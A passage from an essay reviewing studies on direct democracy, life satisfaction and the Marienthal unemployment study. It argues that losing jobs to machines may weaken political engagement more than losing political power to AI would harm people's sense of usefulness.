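Most citizens of democracies already have little say in government, so any sense of usefulness they have probably comes mainly from elsewhere. Switzerland is the best-known place to look for a link between political power and happiness, because its cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws and force referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6 for direct democracy and compared the scores with how satisfied more than 6,000 residents said they were with their lives. For each extra point, the share who were completely satisfied was about three percentage points higher. The effect was smaller for foreigners, who live under the same laws but can't vote on them. Frey and Stutzer concluded that people benefit from taking part, as well as from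 the better policies that referendums may produce.

Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2008) challenged this in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*. German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, and people who speak different languages tend to answer questions about happiness differently. Using newer data and accounting for language and religion, Dorn and colleagues found no reliable link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012) similarly found that people in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with how democracy worked, but no happier.

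The critics have the better case, since culture is an obvious alternative explanation and the original effect disappears when studies control for it. But the Swiss studies only compare voters with other voters who have slightly more say. Even citizens of the least democratic canton can help vote out their government, so comparing cantons can't show how they would feel if they couldn't.

Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) gives a clearer result about a narrower question. Olken studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing projects such as roads and wells. He randomly assigned some to decide by a vote of all the villagers and others to decide at a meeting of representatives. The two methods led to fairly similar choices, but villagers were much more satisfied with the projects, and readier to contribute to them, where everyone could vote. Villagers might therefore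 be less satisfied with a well chosen by an AI than with the same well chosen by their own vote. This is a reason to expect people to resent some of an AI's decisions, but satisfaction with a project is different from having a purpose in life.

So for most people, losing their share of political power would probably do little damage to their sense of being useful. But a town councillor who has spent fifteen years getting a swimming pool built is in the same position as Lee Sedol, and her loss wouldn't show up in a survey of average happiness.

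Marienthal suggests that the greater danger may be the opposite one, that losing work destroys people's interest in politics. An employed metalworker in Vienna who filled in a time sheet spent his evening at a party meeting. The unemployed men of Marienthal had far more time, but the Social Democratic Party there lost a third of its members in four years, even though it charged unemployed members almost nothing. Subscriptions to the party's serious newspaper fell by 60%, while a lighter paper that cost the unemployed more than twice as much lost only 27%. Only 7 of the 37 local Young Socialists were unemployed, and one of their officers gave up politics when he lost his job.

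If jobs keep people interested in public affairs, machines could weaken self-government by taking over most work, long before any machine governed. People could still vote, but fewer would follow the news closely enough to notice what they were losing. Turnout might not reveal the change, since in Marienthal it stayed above 90% throughout because Austrian law required people to vote.
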